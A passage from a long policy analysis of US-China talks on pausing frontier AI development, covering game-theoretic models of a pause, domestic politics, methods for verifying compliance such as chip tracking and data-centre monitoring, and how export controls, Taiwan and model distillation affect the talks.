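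The investment gap is weaker evidence than it looks, because China's state also funds AI and a shortage of advanced chips limits what Chinese companies can spend on training. A government can also pursue both wide adoption and more advanced models, since better models are easier to sell to factories and hospitals. On balance, the public record suggests that the Chinese state gives priority to spreading AI, while a few companies race to the frontier with its approval. If so, Beijing might lose less from a halt to frontier development than Washington assumes. But an agreement that also restricted ordinary models or the chips to run them would threaten the spread of AI, which is the policy Beijing cares about most.

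The third premise is also weak because what China would do if America stopped alone, the situation Trump describes, is a poor guide to what it would do under a joint agreement with inspections. Chinese officials have similar but stronger evidence against America, because Trump has announced that there will be no "brakes". Before the September summit, PBS News' *A global AI safety strategy depends on U.S.-China cooperation* (2026) described this mutual distrust in its headline, "They each see the other as the problem". The best defence of the premise is that a promise from Beijing would not be enough because it might cheat, but the strength of that defence depends on how likely cheating is to be caught.

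### The race as a game

Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on what others decide, helps show how large that chance has to be. Suppose each country either pauses or races, and gets 4 if it races while the other pauses, 3 if both pause, 2 if both race, and 1 if it pauses while the other races. Each box of the table lists the American result first and the Chinese result second.

| | China pauses | China races |
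|---|---|---|
| **United States pauses** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **United States races** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

When neither country can check whether the other has paused, each does better by racing. Its payoff is 4 instead of 3 if the other pauses, and 2 instead of 1 if the other races. Both therefore race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both paused. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Now suppose each side has a chance *p* of catching the other if it cheats. A country that cheats gets 4 if it isn't caught and 2 if it is, because the other side then starts training again. Cheating therefore yields 4(1 − *p*) + 2*p*, or 4 − 2*p*, on average. Keeping the agreement yields 3 as long as the other side keeps it too. The pause holds in this example only if 4 − 2*p* is no more than 3, which means each side must have at least a one-half chance of catching the other.

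The numbers are invented, but changing them shows what verification would have to achieve. If successful cheating is worth 6 because the winner gains lasting power, the necessary chance of detection rises from a half to three quarters, and at 10 it rises to seven eighths. Leaders who believe that the winner takes everything will therefore demand much better verification than leaders who expect a short-lived advantage. Timing matters as much, because if a government that is caught has already gained enough to end up with 3 instead of 2, cheating leaves it no worse off than complying, even when detection is certain. An inspector therefore has to find the forbidden training run well before the developer has a finished model.

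This reasoning assumes that each government most wants to race while the other stops. A government that took the loss of human control seriously might rank the joint pause highest, because a dangerous system could harm its own country as badly as the rival's. If the joint pause is worth 4 and racing alone 3, with the other two values unchanged, neither side wants to cheat on a partner that keeps its word. Each will still race if it expects the other to, because racing together is worth 2 and pausing alone is worth 1.

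Let *q* be a country's confidence that the other will pause. Pausing is worth 4*q* + (1 − *q*) on average and racing is worth 3*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so pausing is the better choice when *q* is above one half. The two governments could get stuck in a race that neither wants because neither is confident enough that the other will pause. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, or an assurance problem. It is easier to solve than the first game because each side only needs evidence that the other has stopped, and neither has to threaten a penalty. But if pausing alone would be a disaster, worth −2 instead of 1, each side has to be more than 80 percent sure that the other will pause.

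Trump's public remarks suggest that he would keep developing AI even if China paused, because he thinks the danger is exaggerated and the prize enormous. Xi's talk of human control might mean that he would pause if the United States did too, but he has not said that he would give up any capability to preserve that control. Even if only one of them would cheat on a pause, the other has to plan for cheating, however much he would like a joint pause.

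### Money, Congress and voters in America

Trump can point to a recent example when he speaks of rules that would destroy trillions of dollars. On November 5, two days after the midterms, the Nasdaq share index fell 5.5 percent, its worst day since April 2025, and the companies in the narrower Nasdaq 100 lost $2.5 trillion in value. *Тръмп е готов да работи с демократите*, from the Bulgarian news site Vesti (2026), linked the election to investors' fears that tighter regulation would slow the industry and its data centres. A one-day fall can have many causes, but if the prospect of regulation can move markets that much, a president who measures success by share prices has a strong reason to avoid announcing a pause.

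The companies are divided over regulation. Leading the Future, a political fund whose backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, raised more than $100 million to help candidates who favour light regulation. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that wants stronger safeguards. By June 2026, some executives who had supported Trump's deregulation were calling his improvised crackdown on their industry worse than anything Biden had proposed (Constantin, 2026, *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation*, drawing on reporting by Politico). They wanted predictable rules rather than a halt to development. Even the employees who signed the July letter asked only for the tools that a later slowdown would need.

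In September, Trump preferred to let AI companies supervise themselves. He and a group of AI executives signed an accord on internal and external reviews of the technology, according to AP's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The same day, House Speaker Mike Johnson promised "steady hands" but no legislation, according to Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026). Senate Republican leader John Thune was more willing to act. *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) reported him saying that guardrails for frontier models "make sense to me".

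The most advanced bill, the Great American AI Act, is about who regulates AI. It grew out of a draft by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, and would stop states from regulating the development of models for three years but still let them regulate how models are used, according to Townhall's *Governors Admit They Don't Understand AI* (2026). It would also give a federal centre for AI standards and testing $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. Obernolte hopes the House will approve it before the new Congress meets on January 3, according to *Республиканцы в США пытаются закрепить слабое регулирование ИИ* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Vedomosti. States have resisted being overruled before. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 against a ten-year freeze on state AI laws, and that December Trump tried to limit those laws by executive order.

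A new Democratic majority may well pass stricter rules on testing and reporting, but a pause is much less likely. Ansari, Casar and Sanders have called for one as individual members, and no leader of either party has adopted their position. Trump could also veto any such bill, and overriding him would take a two-thirds vote in both chambers.

Voters are more cautious than their leaders, but they also want contradictory things. In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80 percent of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed. A similar share thought it at least somewhat important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. A poll for the Future of Life Institute the same year found that 64 percent opposed developing superhuman AI until it is proven safe, or ever, although the institute campaigns for that position. These surveys show support for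 a slowdown in general, but not whether voters would accept one if they thought China was still going ahead.

Opposition to data centres has had a more immediate effect, because people vote on power bills, noise and water use where they live. Trump responded in November that towns should make the developers pay. "Don't shut them off," he said, according to KJZZ. Local refusals could slow American AI development without a treaty, but they would not slow China's, so they may strengthen the case in Washington for racing.

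### What is known of the debate in China

Much less is publicly known about the pressures on Xi. He faces no election, no newspaper may campaign against his policy, and companies lobby out of sight. Chinese leaders nevertheless discuss the dangers of AI openly. In April 2025 Xi told the Politburo, the party's top decision-making group, that the technology brought risks never seen before, and called for early-warning and emergency-response systems. Some prominent Chinese scientists go further than the government. Andrew Yao, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, signed the 2025 statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence. He was not punished, which suggests that the subject isn't forbidden, though it is weak evidence of how much influence he has.

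Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on September 13, a day after Amodei's, describing AI risks that came mostly from American models and foreign spies. He warned that foreign organisations could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, with serious risks for China's critical infrastructure, and that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten the country's political and ideological security. He wanted China to speed up work on a system for managing AI risks. An official with those fears has a reason to support an incident channel or limits on military use, but also a reason to want Chinese models as good as the American ones. Bessent has roughly the same aim for American models.

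## How each side could check that the other had paused

Neither government is likely to pause on the other's word. When asked about pausing dangerous AI development, Vice President JD Vance replied, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" The remark appears in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026), a conference paper on monitoring data centres.

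To answer Vance's question, inspectors would have to find out whether China had undeclared data centres, what its declared ones were doing, and whether its researchers were making progress that needed very little compute. China would have to find out the same about the United States. Chip records and satellite images help mainly with finding hidden data centres, while monitoring devices work only where a government has let inspectors in. All of these methods could miss a better training method that a small team developed on a few machines. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) points out that a country that wanted to cheat would look for the weakest spot in a verification system, so the system's chance of catching it is roughly the chance of catching it there.

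Most proposals start with chips. The UN's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) describes computing power as one of the most promising things to check, partly because frontier AI cannot do without it. Chips are also physical objects that inspectors can count, whereas anyone can copy code in seconds. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) set out an early design in which software built into the chips would occasionally save a snapshot of a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. Developers would keep enough records to prove how they had produced those weights, and governments would monitor chip sales to stop anyone building up a large untracked stock. Later proposals keep much of this structure, but several would put the monitoring equipment outside the chip.

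### How much hardware a forbidden run needs

If a chip like Nvidia's H100, a common AI processor, performs 4×10¹⁴ useful operations a second, it performs about 3.1×10²¹ in 90 days. A training run of 10²⁶ operations (FLOP) in that time would therefore need about 32,000 chips. If each chip draws 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the servers and cooling, the site would need about 45 megawatts (MW). Other training runs would need sites of very different sizes.

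| Training run | Duration | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 90 days | 320,000 | 450 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 90 days | 32,000 | 45 MW |
| 10²⁶ FLOP | 2 years | 4,000 | 5.5 MW |
| 10²⁴ FLOP | 90 days | 320 | 0.45 MW |

A 45 MW site is a large industrial building with a high-capacity power connection, while 320 chips would fit in part of an ordinary office block. A developer can also use fewer chips by taking longer. The site is then harder to notice, but inspectors have two years instead of three months to find it, and the developer loses most of the speed that made cheating attractive.

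The difficulty of the search therefore depends largely on where the limit is set. Published proposals for a ban range from 10²⁴ FLOP, the main limit in the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty, to 10²⁷ FLOP. The draft treaty would also require monitoring of any cluster larger than 16 H100s. This threshold is reasonable in principle, because on the assumptions above, 16 chips would need about five years to complete a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. But it is unclear whether anybody could find an undeclared cluster of a few hundred chips.

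### Finding data centres that nobody has declared

Analysts can search satellite images for data centres without the other country's permission. They look for buildings with more cooling equipment than their size would explain, then compare them with building permits and company documents. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that this works reliably above about 10 MW, which it equates with roughly 10,000 H100s. A data centre of that size usually has cooling towers or large water chillers. One with 1,000 chips can use the kind of air-cooled equipment found at hospitals and supermarkets, and 100 chips fit in a 12-metre container.

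The 10 MW figure comes from one study that used public images. Its software found every data centre above that size in the sample and missed all four below it. Four misses are weak evidence for an exact limit, and intelligence agencies may well do better. Still, the explanation about cooling makes sense, and it suggests that analysts would see the 45 MW site in the example and miss the 0.45 MW one.

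This assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten think outsiders could not fully rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 or even 100,000 chips, though the larger one would be hard to conceal. The run with 32,000 chips falls within that range, so satellite images alone could not prove that it wasn't happening.

Each country could also check the other's electricity records. Data centres tend to draw a steady load day and night, while most offices and shops use much less at night. A 2023 estimate put the number of data centres above 10 MW at between 335 and 1,325 worldwide, which would be a manageable number to investigate, even with smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also on the list. Above 0.1 MW, the estimate was 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, which would be hard to pick out from millions of ordinary businesses with similar bills.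 Each country's inspectors would also depend on the other country's power companies for honest records.

Chip accounting avoids some of this searching by starting at the factory. Inspectors would record each AI chip when it was made, follow it through testing and packaging, and confirm that it reached a data centre open to inspection. From then until the owners destroyed the chips, inspectors would visit random samples to check that they were still there. Tracking is easier because a few companies dominate the supply chain. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the special memory that AI chips need, and only ASML in the Netherlands makes the most advanced lithography machines. But China also makes some AI chips, so Beijing would have to open its factories to inspectors too.

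*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that inspectors could immediately start visiting declared data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras to ensure that none leave, if governments gave them access. Chips could also report their own location by answering coded messages, because the delay in each reply shows roughly how far away the chip is. This would reduce the need for visits, but it works only while the key inside each chip stays secret.

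The chips already in use are the larger problem. Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace many of the others, but that about a million would remain untraced. If those chips were as powerful as H100s, they could do about 30 runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. Knowing who owns a chip also doesn't reveal where it is. Epoch identified the data centres that house only 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large data centres.

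To rule out a single hidden training run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days, investigators could lose track of at most about one chip in 630, or one in 63,000 for a run of 10²⁴ FLOP. Plan A, a proposal for joint US-China regulation from the American forecasting group AI Futures Project, would track 98.5 percent of chips, according to the summary *AI Futures Project Releases Plan A* (2026). The untracked 1.5 percent of today's stock would be about 300,000 chips, enough for nine 10²⁶ FLOP runs at once.

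Tracking 98.5 percent of chips would still be useful. If a rival discovered a government's 300,000 hidden chips, it could restart training with millions of its own. And if inspectors controlled all new production, the hidden stock could not grow and would fall further behind the latest hardware each year.

### Checking what declared data centres do

The surest way to prove that a data centre is not training a model is to switch it off. Inspectors can watch the power supply and seal the equipment without knowing anything about the owner's software. The Institute for Progress, an American policy organisation, argued in summer 2026 that a reliable agreement made today would probably need measures this blunt. It warned that without better technology, pacing AI development could become "a euphemism for pausing it".

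A complete shutdown is easier to check than a slowdown. But most proposals for a pause would let people keep using existing models, often on the same chips that developers use for training. Inspectors would have to tell training from use, and researchers have suggested several ways to do it.

One way to check a pause is to have AI chips record how they are used. A security feature called secure boot lets a chip start only with approved software, which could keep a signed record of which program the chip ran and which model it produced. Baker and colleagues think this would give inspectors the clearest view, but they doubt that current chips are secure enough. Intel reported 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of such security features. Each government would also have to trust the other country's chips. If four million H100s turned out to be insecure, replacing them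 at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

Separate devices avoid part of that problem. Chips that train a large model together exchange huge amounts of data, and *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) identifies the fast connections between them as a good place to check what a cluster can do. A network tap on these connections would record a sample of the traffic, and inspectors would compare it with what the operator said the cluster was doing. Engineers could add taps to existing data centres without replacing the AI chips, though the strongest versions need new equipment next to the chips. The conference paper that quotes Vance proposes recording all the data that enters and leaves a cluster, which would not require a processor that both sides trust. Its method gives evidence only about declared clusters, not hidden ones.

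Power meters and other sensors could show whether a data centre was doing more work than its operator had declared. Inspectors would estimate how much electricity the declared work should need and investigate any large excess. The method is much better at finding big violations than small ones. In a data centre with 100,000 chips, a secret run of 10²⁶ FLOP would occupy about a third of them for 90 days. But a measurement error of 1 percent could conceal the use of 1,000 chips, which could complete three runs of 10²⁴ FLOP in the same time.

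Inspectors could also repeat parts of a declared training run. The developer would save the model at regular intervals. Inspectors would pick some intervals at random, run the same code on the same data using chips they trusted, and see whether they got nearly the same result. If the developer had falsified 1 percent of the intervals, 300 random checks would find at least one false interval about 95 percent of the time, because the chance of missing them all is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. If only 0.1 percent were false, inspectors would need about 3,000 checks for the same odds.

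Those figures hold only if a check always exposes a false record. Chips do not always give exactly the same answer twice, so inspectors have to allow small differences, and a dishonest developer may be able to fake a record that passes. Baker and colleagues treat better tests for such fakes as an open research problem. Re-running also shows only that declared work is genuine, so inspectors would still need taps or sensors to discover work that the operator had left out of the record.

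Several imperfect methods can make a fairly good system if they fail for different reasons. Three independent checks that each catch half of all violations would together catch seven eighths. That is more than the three quarters required in the earlier race example when the winner expected lasting power. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) compares this to slices of Swiss cheese whose holes do not line up. However, a government that controls the building, the staff and the power supply may be able to defeat several checks at once. Checks inside declared data centres also would not detect a hidden data centre.

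### Research that needs few chips

A new training method can make a forbidden ability possible on permitted hardware, so compute thresholds become less effective over time. Researchers can test many ideas on small models, and the result may be a few pages of code. Counting chips and measuring traffic therefore reveal little of this research.

Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would enforce its research ban partly through legal prohibitions, because a limit on FLOP would not stop the banned research. Governments would mostly need information from researchers themselves to know whether people were obeying such a ban.

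A whistleblower programme could protect and reward employees who report violations. Inspectors could also interview staff separately and look for contradictions. Neither method needs new technology, and both can help detect hidden data centres as well as secret research. Baker and colleagues say it is unclear how well these methods would work, because that depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. A large data centre needs builders, electricians, buyers and engineers, any of whom might talk, but a secret research group could consist of a few people who believe they are serving their country.

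The two countries also differ in how easily people can speak out. More than a thousand employees of frontier AI companies publicly signed the July letter on pacing. A Chinese engineer who told foreign inspectors about a state project would probably face far greater danger than an American who did the same, although the American could also go to prison for revealing classified work. Unless both governments gave real protection to people who reported to inspectors, Washington would have reason to expect fewer warnings from China than Beijing would get from the United States.

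Intelligence agencies can look for violations without the other government's consent by intercepting communications, recruiting sources and watching who buys chips. IFP recommends that American agencies devote more effort to Chinese AI companies, and expects intelligence agencies to play a large part if governments want a deal before other methods are ready. But an agency that discovers a violation may be unable to prove it publicly without exposing its source. Spies also can't reliably follow every computation in a rival's data centres, according to *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025).

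Plan A would try to make AI research open. *Total research transparency would be nice* (2026) supports this, arguing that people could then learn which lines of work are frightening and stop them. If most researchers had to publish, a group that went silent might stand out. But publication would also teach everyone else, including developers in countries outside the agreement, how to get more from their chips. *Additional research for Plan A* suggests a version that limits compute more and algorithms less, partly because it would be easier to enforce.

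Baker and colleagues' proposal does not cover small-scale computing. They doubt that governments could indefinitely prevent people from reaching a given level of AI ability, and would use inspections to monitor the most advanced AI development while others prepare defences. This approach is realistic for a pause of a few years but would be a poor basis for a permanent ban.

### Why a pause gets harder to check as it goes on

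Chips also accumulate while training is on hold. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), by the economist Li Gan of Texas A&M University, models the effect. In its example, a country six months behind the leader needs 12 months to catch up if it secretly carries on after the leader stops. Catching up takes longer than six months because the country has less to copy as it gets closer.

Suppose both countries stop training but keep installing chips, so that their compute doubles every six months. If the follower starts cheating after two years, its larger stock of chips lets it reach the old frontier in 5.7 months. The leader then has less than half as long to detect this and respond, so it needs more intensive monitoring. In Gan's example, after 18.9 months that monitoring costs more than a country gains from the agreement. The agreement could last 31.8 months if monitoring cost half as much,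 but the countries would have no basis for an agreement if monitoring cost twice as much.

Gan assumes the values behind these results, so they don't forecast how long a real pause would last. The mechanism is plausible, though, and the dates are a concern for Plan A, which calls for a pause from 2035 to 2040. Negotiators who care about verification should also care about chip production, because if fewer new chips came into use during a pause, a cheater would take longer to catch up and inspectors would have more time to detect the cheating.

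### What inspectors might learn

In Gan's model, monitoring uses up resources, but governments may worry more about losing secrets. Someone who copies a frontier model's weights has the model without paying to train it. An inspection could also reveal how an army uses AI or where its computers are. The other side might want to see a chip's design to check that it has no hidden functions, but Nvidia and Huawei guard their designs closely. A monitoring device could itself contain tools for spying or sabotage.

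This gives both governments a legitimate reason to refuse inspections, as well as a convenient excuse. Trump said before the September summit that he did not want to open up American AI to China. A team counting chips in China for a treaty would also be collecting information useful for American export controls, which Chinese officials could hardly ignore. Inspectors would need to see the most at data centres doing the most sensitive work to be sure that it was allowed, but those are the sites that owners would least want to show them.

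The most detailed answer is to let a computer see the secrets and tell people only the verdict. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre that both countries build and guard. The process would work roughly as follows:

1. While a declared data centre runs, approved equipment produces a short code from its data, called a cryptographic commitment. The code does not reveal the data, but nobody can change the data later without failing to match it.
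2. The operator sends the encrypted data to the neutral data centre, where a program confirms that it matches the code.
3. The program then runs tests that the inspectors have supplied, for example to see whether a training run exceeded its limit.
4. Only the result comes out, ideally no more than "pass" or "fail".

An inspector who can report only a single word has very little room to smuggle out a model. One word is enough to answer whether a run exceeded 10²⁴ FLOP, but it is much less useful for deciding whether research was dangerous, because people might want to read the work and argue about it. The building would also have to withstand two of the most capable intelligence services in the world, each with a strong motive to break in. Harack and colleagues say researchers still need to work out how to build one that is secure enough.

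Baker and colleagues suggest that both countries use the same simple, public design for taps and sensors. Each could scan the devices, take apart a random sample and keep them off the internet. IFP mentions a newer idea, in which a trusted AI system examines the sensitive material, gives a minimal answer and then has its memory erased. That could handle questions too complicated for a fixed program, but the two governments would first have to agree on an AI system that neither had tampered with.

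Military computing is even harder to check. Governments could keep AI chips away from other secret equipment, so that inspectors could visit one without seeing the other. Harack and colleagues also want research on data centres in containers, which an army could move to an undisclosed place after inspection, with monitoring equipment still attached. Harack (2026) argues in *AI Verification* that new tools could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That seems achievable for ordinary commercial data centres, but an army would have to accept some loss of secrecy, because the other side would at least learn how many AI chips it had.

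### How close the methods are to working

Harack and colleagues judged in 2025 that countries could not yet verify compliance with rules on what data centres compute, but probably could after a few years of serious effort. They thought devices outside the chip might take as little as several months to design, build and install, while new features inside chips would take years to spread. They expected verification of AI in weapons to remain limited even after five years of work. So the promise on military decisions that Bessent described after Shenzhen would be harder to check than a pause in large training runs, although it would require less of either country.

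Baker and colleagues, who interviewed 18 experts, also concluded that governments could eventually be confident in their checks on large-scale AI. They gave no date, and warned that people could probably get around the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. The two reports are compatible, because a company might build a working network tap in months, but finding out whether a hostile government can fool it could take much longer.

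Engineers have since begun to test some of the equipment. Amodo is building a pilot that combines network taps with re-running work on a rack of Nvidia H200s, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*. Another company, Lucid Computing, has fitted monitoring equipment to H100 servers and lets a government-funded team attack it and publish the failures. Amodo sells engineering in this field and so has an interest in sounding hopeful, but published failures would be better evidence than most of the literature now offers. At an earlier stage, *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* presents a design for readers to find faults in before anyone attacks the system in a laboratory.

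Verification is arguably the main technical obstacle to a pause. No government has used these methods together against a determined opponent, and hidden chips become much harder to find as the limit falls. Even a perfect tap in every declared data centre would not answer Vance's question if China might have 320 chips elsewhere.

There is also a good case that the problem is solvable but neglected, at least for large runs. IFP says that by some optimistic measures "barely 50 people" worldwide work on the technical side, and that no organisation is responsible for having the technology ready when governments need it. It estimates that an ideal cluster for testing prototypes might cost tens of millions of dollars, a small sum for either government. With so few people working on it, the lack of a finished system is weak evidence that one is impossible. Calling the work "unfunded" goes slightly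 too far, since Lucid's testers have government money, but the effort is tiny compared with what an agreement would require.

Neither president has asked for a pause, so neither government has had an urgent reason to fund ways to verify one. The published accounts of their AI dialogue mention no work on verification. The two governments may also lack the right people to do it. The Asia Society found that neither country had clearly put one institution in charge of evaluating frontier AI, let alone negotiating over its risks.

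IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to prepare verification measures with China. The two governments could do this without agreeing to a pause, starting by comparing ways to count chips or by attacking the same prototype tap to test it. Inspections of declared sites could begin soon after an agreement, but the other measures still have to be developed. If officials wait for a crisis to develop them, they may have to choose between switching off whole data centres and trusting each other.

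## How chip export controls, trade and Taiwan affect AI talks

AI has always shared the agenda of US-China summits with older disputes over tariffs, minerals, chips and Taiwan. This allows linkage, where progress on one issue depends on concessions in another. A government may create this link on purpose, such as by refusing to discuss AI risks until it gets chips. It can also happen unintentionally, when a dispute over one issue sours talks on the others.

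The September 2026 Washington summit dealt with AI alongside trade. The Straits Times' *China says US trade truce extension creates space to advance talks* (2026) listed its results as a two-month extension of the truce, talks on tariff cuts, a working group on agriculture, a deal on American coal, more flights and the AI communication plans. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent negotiates both the truce and the AI dialogue with Vice Premier He Lifeng. His department and the National Security Council also directed the writing of new chip controls in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). These roles make it easier for him to trade concessions on one issue for concessions on another, but they also make it hard for Chinese officials to treat his AI talks as separate from his chip policy.

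### Taiwan and the suspended nuclear talks

American and Chinese officials met in Washington in November 2023 for rare talks on nuclear arms control. In July 2024 China's foreign ministry said it would hold off on another round because the United States kept selling weapons to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. A month earlier the US government had approved selling the island about $360 million in drones and missiles. The State Department said the suspension made an arms race more likely.

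Taiwan may not have been the whole reason. American officials had already complained that China was not responding to their proposals for reducing nuclear risks. China had about 500 warheads at the time, against roughly 3,700 in the American military stockpile, so Beijing had little interest in talks that might lead to limits while it was so far behind. The arms sales gave it a reason it could state in public. A government that was behind in AI and did not want a pause could cite arms sales to Taiwan in the same way.

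Beijing chooses when to link Taiwan to other talks. About six weeks after it suspended the nuclear talks, it agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, and that November Xi agreed in Lima that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In December 2025 the Trump administration approved around $11 billion in arms for Taiwan. China imposed sanctions on American defence companies but still received Trump in Beijing five months later. A dispute over Taiwan seems most likely to end talks that Beijing already had little interest in.

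Tension over Taiwan can also cut off channels that both sides need. After Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan in August 2022, Beijing suspended climate talks and cancelled several military ones. The two governments did not agree to resume the military talks until they met at Woodside 15 months later. The AI incident channel could also be suspended during a crisis over Taiwan, when officials would be most likely to mistake an accident for an attack. An agreed pause would be even more fragile, because if either government sent the other's inspectors home during a crisis, each would have to assume that the other had started training again.

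An American president cannot easily remove this risk, because a 1979 law commits the United States to making defensive weapons available to Taiwan. Taiwan also makes almost all advanced AI processors, so a blockade would slow American AI development even without a treaty.

### Chip controls from 2022 to the H200

In October 2022 the United States restricted sales to China of its most advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Nvidia, the leading designer of AI chips, responded by selling China versions of its chips with slower connections between them. A year later, four weeks before the Woodside summit, the Commerce Department widened the rules to cover those versions. According to a release from the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the new rules set a presumption of denial for China and other countries under an American arms embargo, meaning that officials refuse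 a licence unless the seller shows a good reason to grant it.

China has responded to US export controls with restrictions of its own. In December 2024 the Biden administration added 140 organisations, most of them in China, to its trade blacklist, the Entity List. China then announced a ban on sales to the United States of gallium, germanium and antimony, which manufacturers use in semiconductors and military equipment, according to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *BIS further targets China's ability to produce advanced semiconductors* (2024). The ban was a serious threat because China makes 99 percent of the world's low-purity gallium.

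By then Nvidia was selling China the H20, a chip it had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The Trump administration began requiring licences for it in April 2025, then let sales resume in July. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the reversal was part of a trade deal over rare-earth magnets. In August Nvidia agreed to give the US government 15 percent of its revenue from these sales. But Chinese regulators questioned Nvidia about possible security flaws in the H20, which the company denied, and officials discouraged Chinese companies from buying it.

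In December 2025 Trump agreed to sell China the H200, which is more than six times as fast as the H20 by the US government's measure. Under the rule that followed, published in the Federal Register (2026), officials consider sales case by case. Sellers may send China no more than half as many of the chips as they supply to American customers, and an independent American laboratory has to test them first. Washington also takes a quarter of the revenue. Shortly before the May summit it cleared about ten Chinese companies to buy up to 75,000 H200s each, but no chips had arrived when the summit ended, according to The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails*. Deliveries had started by July but were still minimal.

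Beijing may be reluctant to buy the chips because it wants Chinese companies to support Huawei and other domestic chipmakers. It also fears depending on a supplier that Washington can cut off. If the ten companies had bought their full allowance, they would have had about 750,000 chips, enough for more than 20 training runs of 10²⁶ FLOP at once. The Lowy Institute, an Australian research organisation, called the approvals an "olive branch" that left American policy otherwise unchanged.

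### Rented chips abroad

Chinese companies can also use American chips without importing them, by renting time in data centres in countries such as Singapore. Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips* cited an estimate by the Institute for Progress that such rentals could supply a quarter of China's AI computing capacity by the end of 2026 and a third by the end of 2027.

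On November 16, three days before the Shenzhen summit, Washington moved to restrict Chinese companies' access to computing power in data centres worldwide. Under the new rule, suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that they know will give a Chinese company access to computing power above a set limit. The limit equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100s, according to The Vanguard USA. It applies to a single data centre or to several linked ones. The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026) explained that data centres that already provide more have 90 days to obtain a licence, and that officials will consider applications case by case. The rule also requires licences for shipments to Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, with exceptions for American companies that report on their chips.

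At the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 750 chips could perform about 2.3×10²⁴ FLOP in 90 days. That is close to what DeepSeek used for its V3 model, but a run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take more than ten years on the same chips. Without a licence, a Chinese company could rent enough linked chips to train a modest model but not a new frontier one. The United States had in effect limited the compute China could use for training overseas without accepting a limit itself.

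China's commerce ministry said the rule departed from "the important consensus reached by the two heads of state", according to Global Times' *China strongly opposes US restrictions on remote access to advanced semiconductors* (2026). The ministry did not say what consensus it meant, and without a joint text outsiders cannot check whether the rule departed from it. The ministry also threatened countermeasures, but a week later it extended the suspension of its minerals ban.

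### The dispute over distillation

Export controls cover chips, but Chinese developers can also use distillation, which means training their own models on American models' answers. Three weeks before Trump's visit to Beijing in May, the White House accused actors based mostly in China, in a memo, of doing this on an "industrial scale" through disguised accounts, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026).

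The FBI, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency repeated the charge in a joint advisory on September 8, about two weeks before Xi's visit to Washington. They accused DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and others of extracting abilities from the best American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness", according to AP's *China Hits Back at US Claims of 'Malicious' AI Distillation* (2026). The companies allegedly shared premium subscriptions among teams of developers and used intermediaries to get around blocks on Chinese users. Anthropic separately claimed that three Chinese laboratories had held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*.

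China's commerce ministry rejected the accusation the next day, without denying that Chinese companies use distillation. It said that American companies distil Chinese models too, and that security agencies were helping private companies protect a monopoly. In the full statement, translated in National Law Review's *China’s Commerce Ministry Rejects U.S. Accusations of “Industrial-Scale” AI Distillation* (2026), the ministry promised countermeasures if Washington used the issue to suppress Chinese companies. It also said that Beijing was still willing to hold the AI dialogue, on the basis of "equality, mutual benefit, and win-win cooperation".

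The ministry is right that many developers use distillation. But the American companies forbid rivals to distill their models and try to keep Chinese users out, whereas Chinese companies publish many of their models for others to build on. The agencies also made a stronger claim, quoted by CyberScoop, that distillation forms "the core" of the Chinese companies' strategy. Outsiders cannot easily check this because it depends on what else went into the Chinese models.

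Bessent threatened sanctions over distillation, which means training a new model on an existing model's answers. He said the same day that because the Chinese distil American models, "they can never get ahead of us". If he is right, China would have trouble taking the lead during an American pause, since its developers would soon run out of new models to copy. They could still catch up by distilling the models already on sale, so a pause that allowed people to keep using those models would need a rule on using their answers to train new ones.

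### The case that controls make restraint possible

Some people who worry about AI risk, Amodei among them, support export controls because they want the United States to be able to slow down safely. The argument has four steps:

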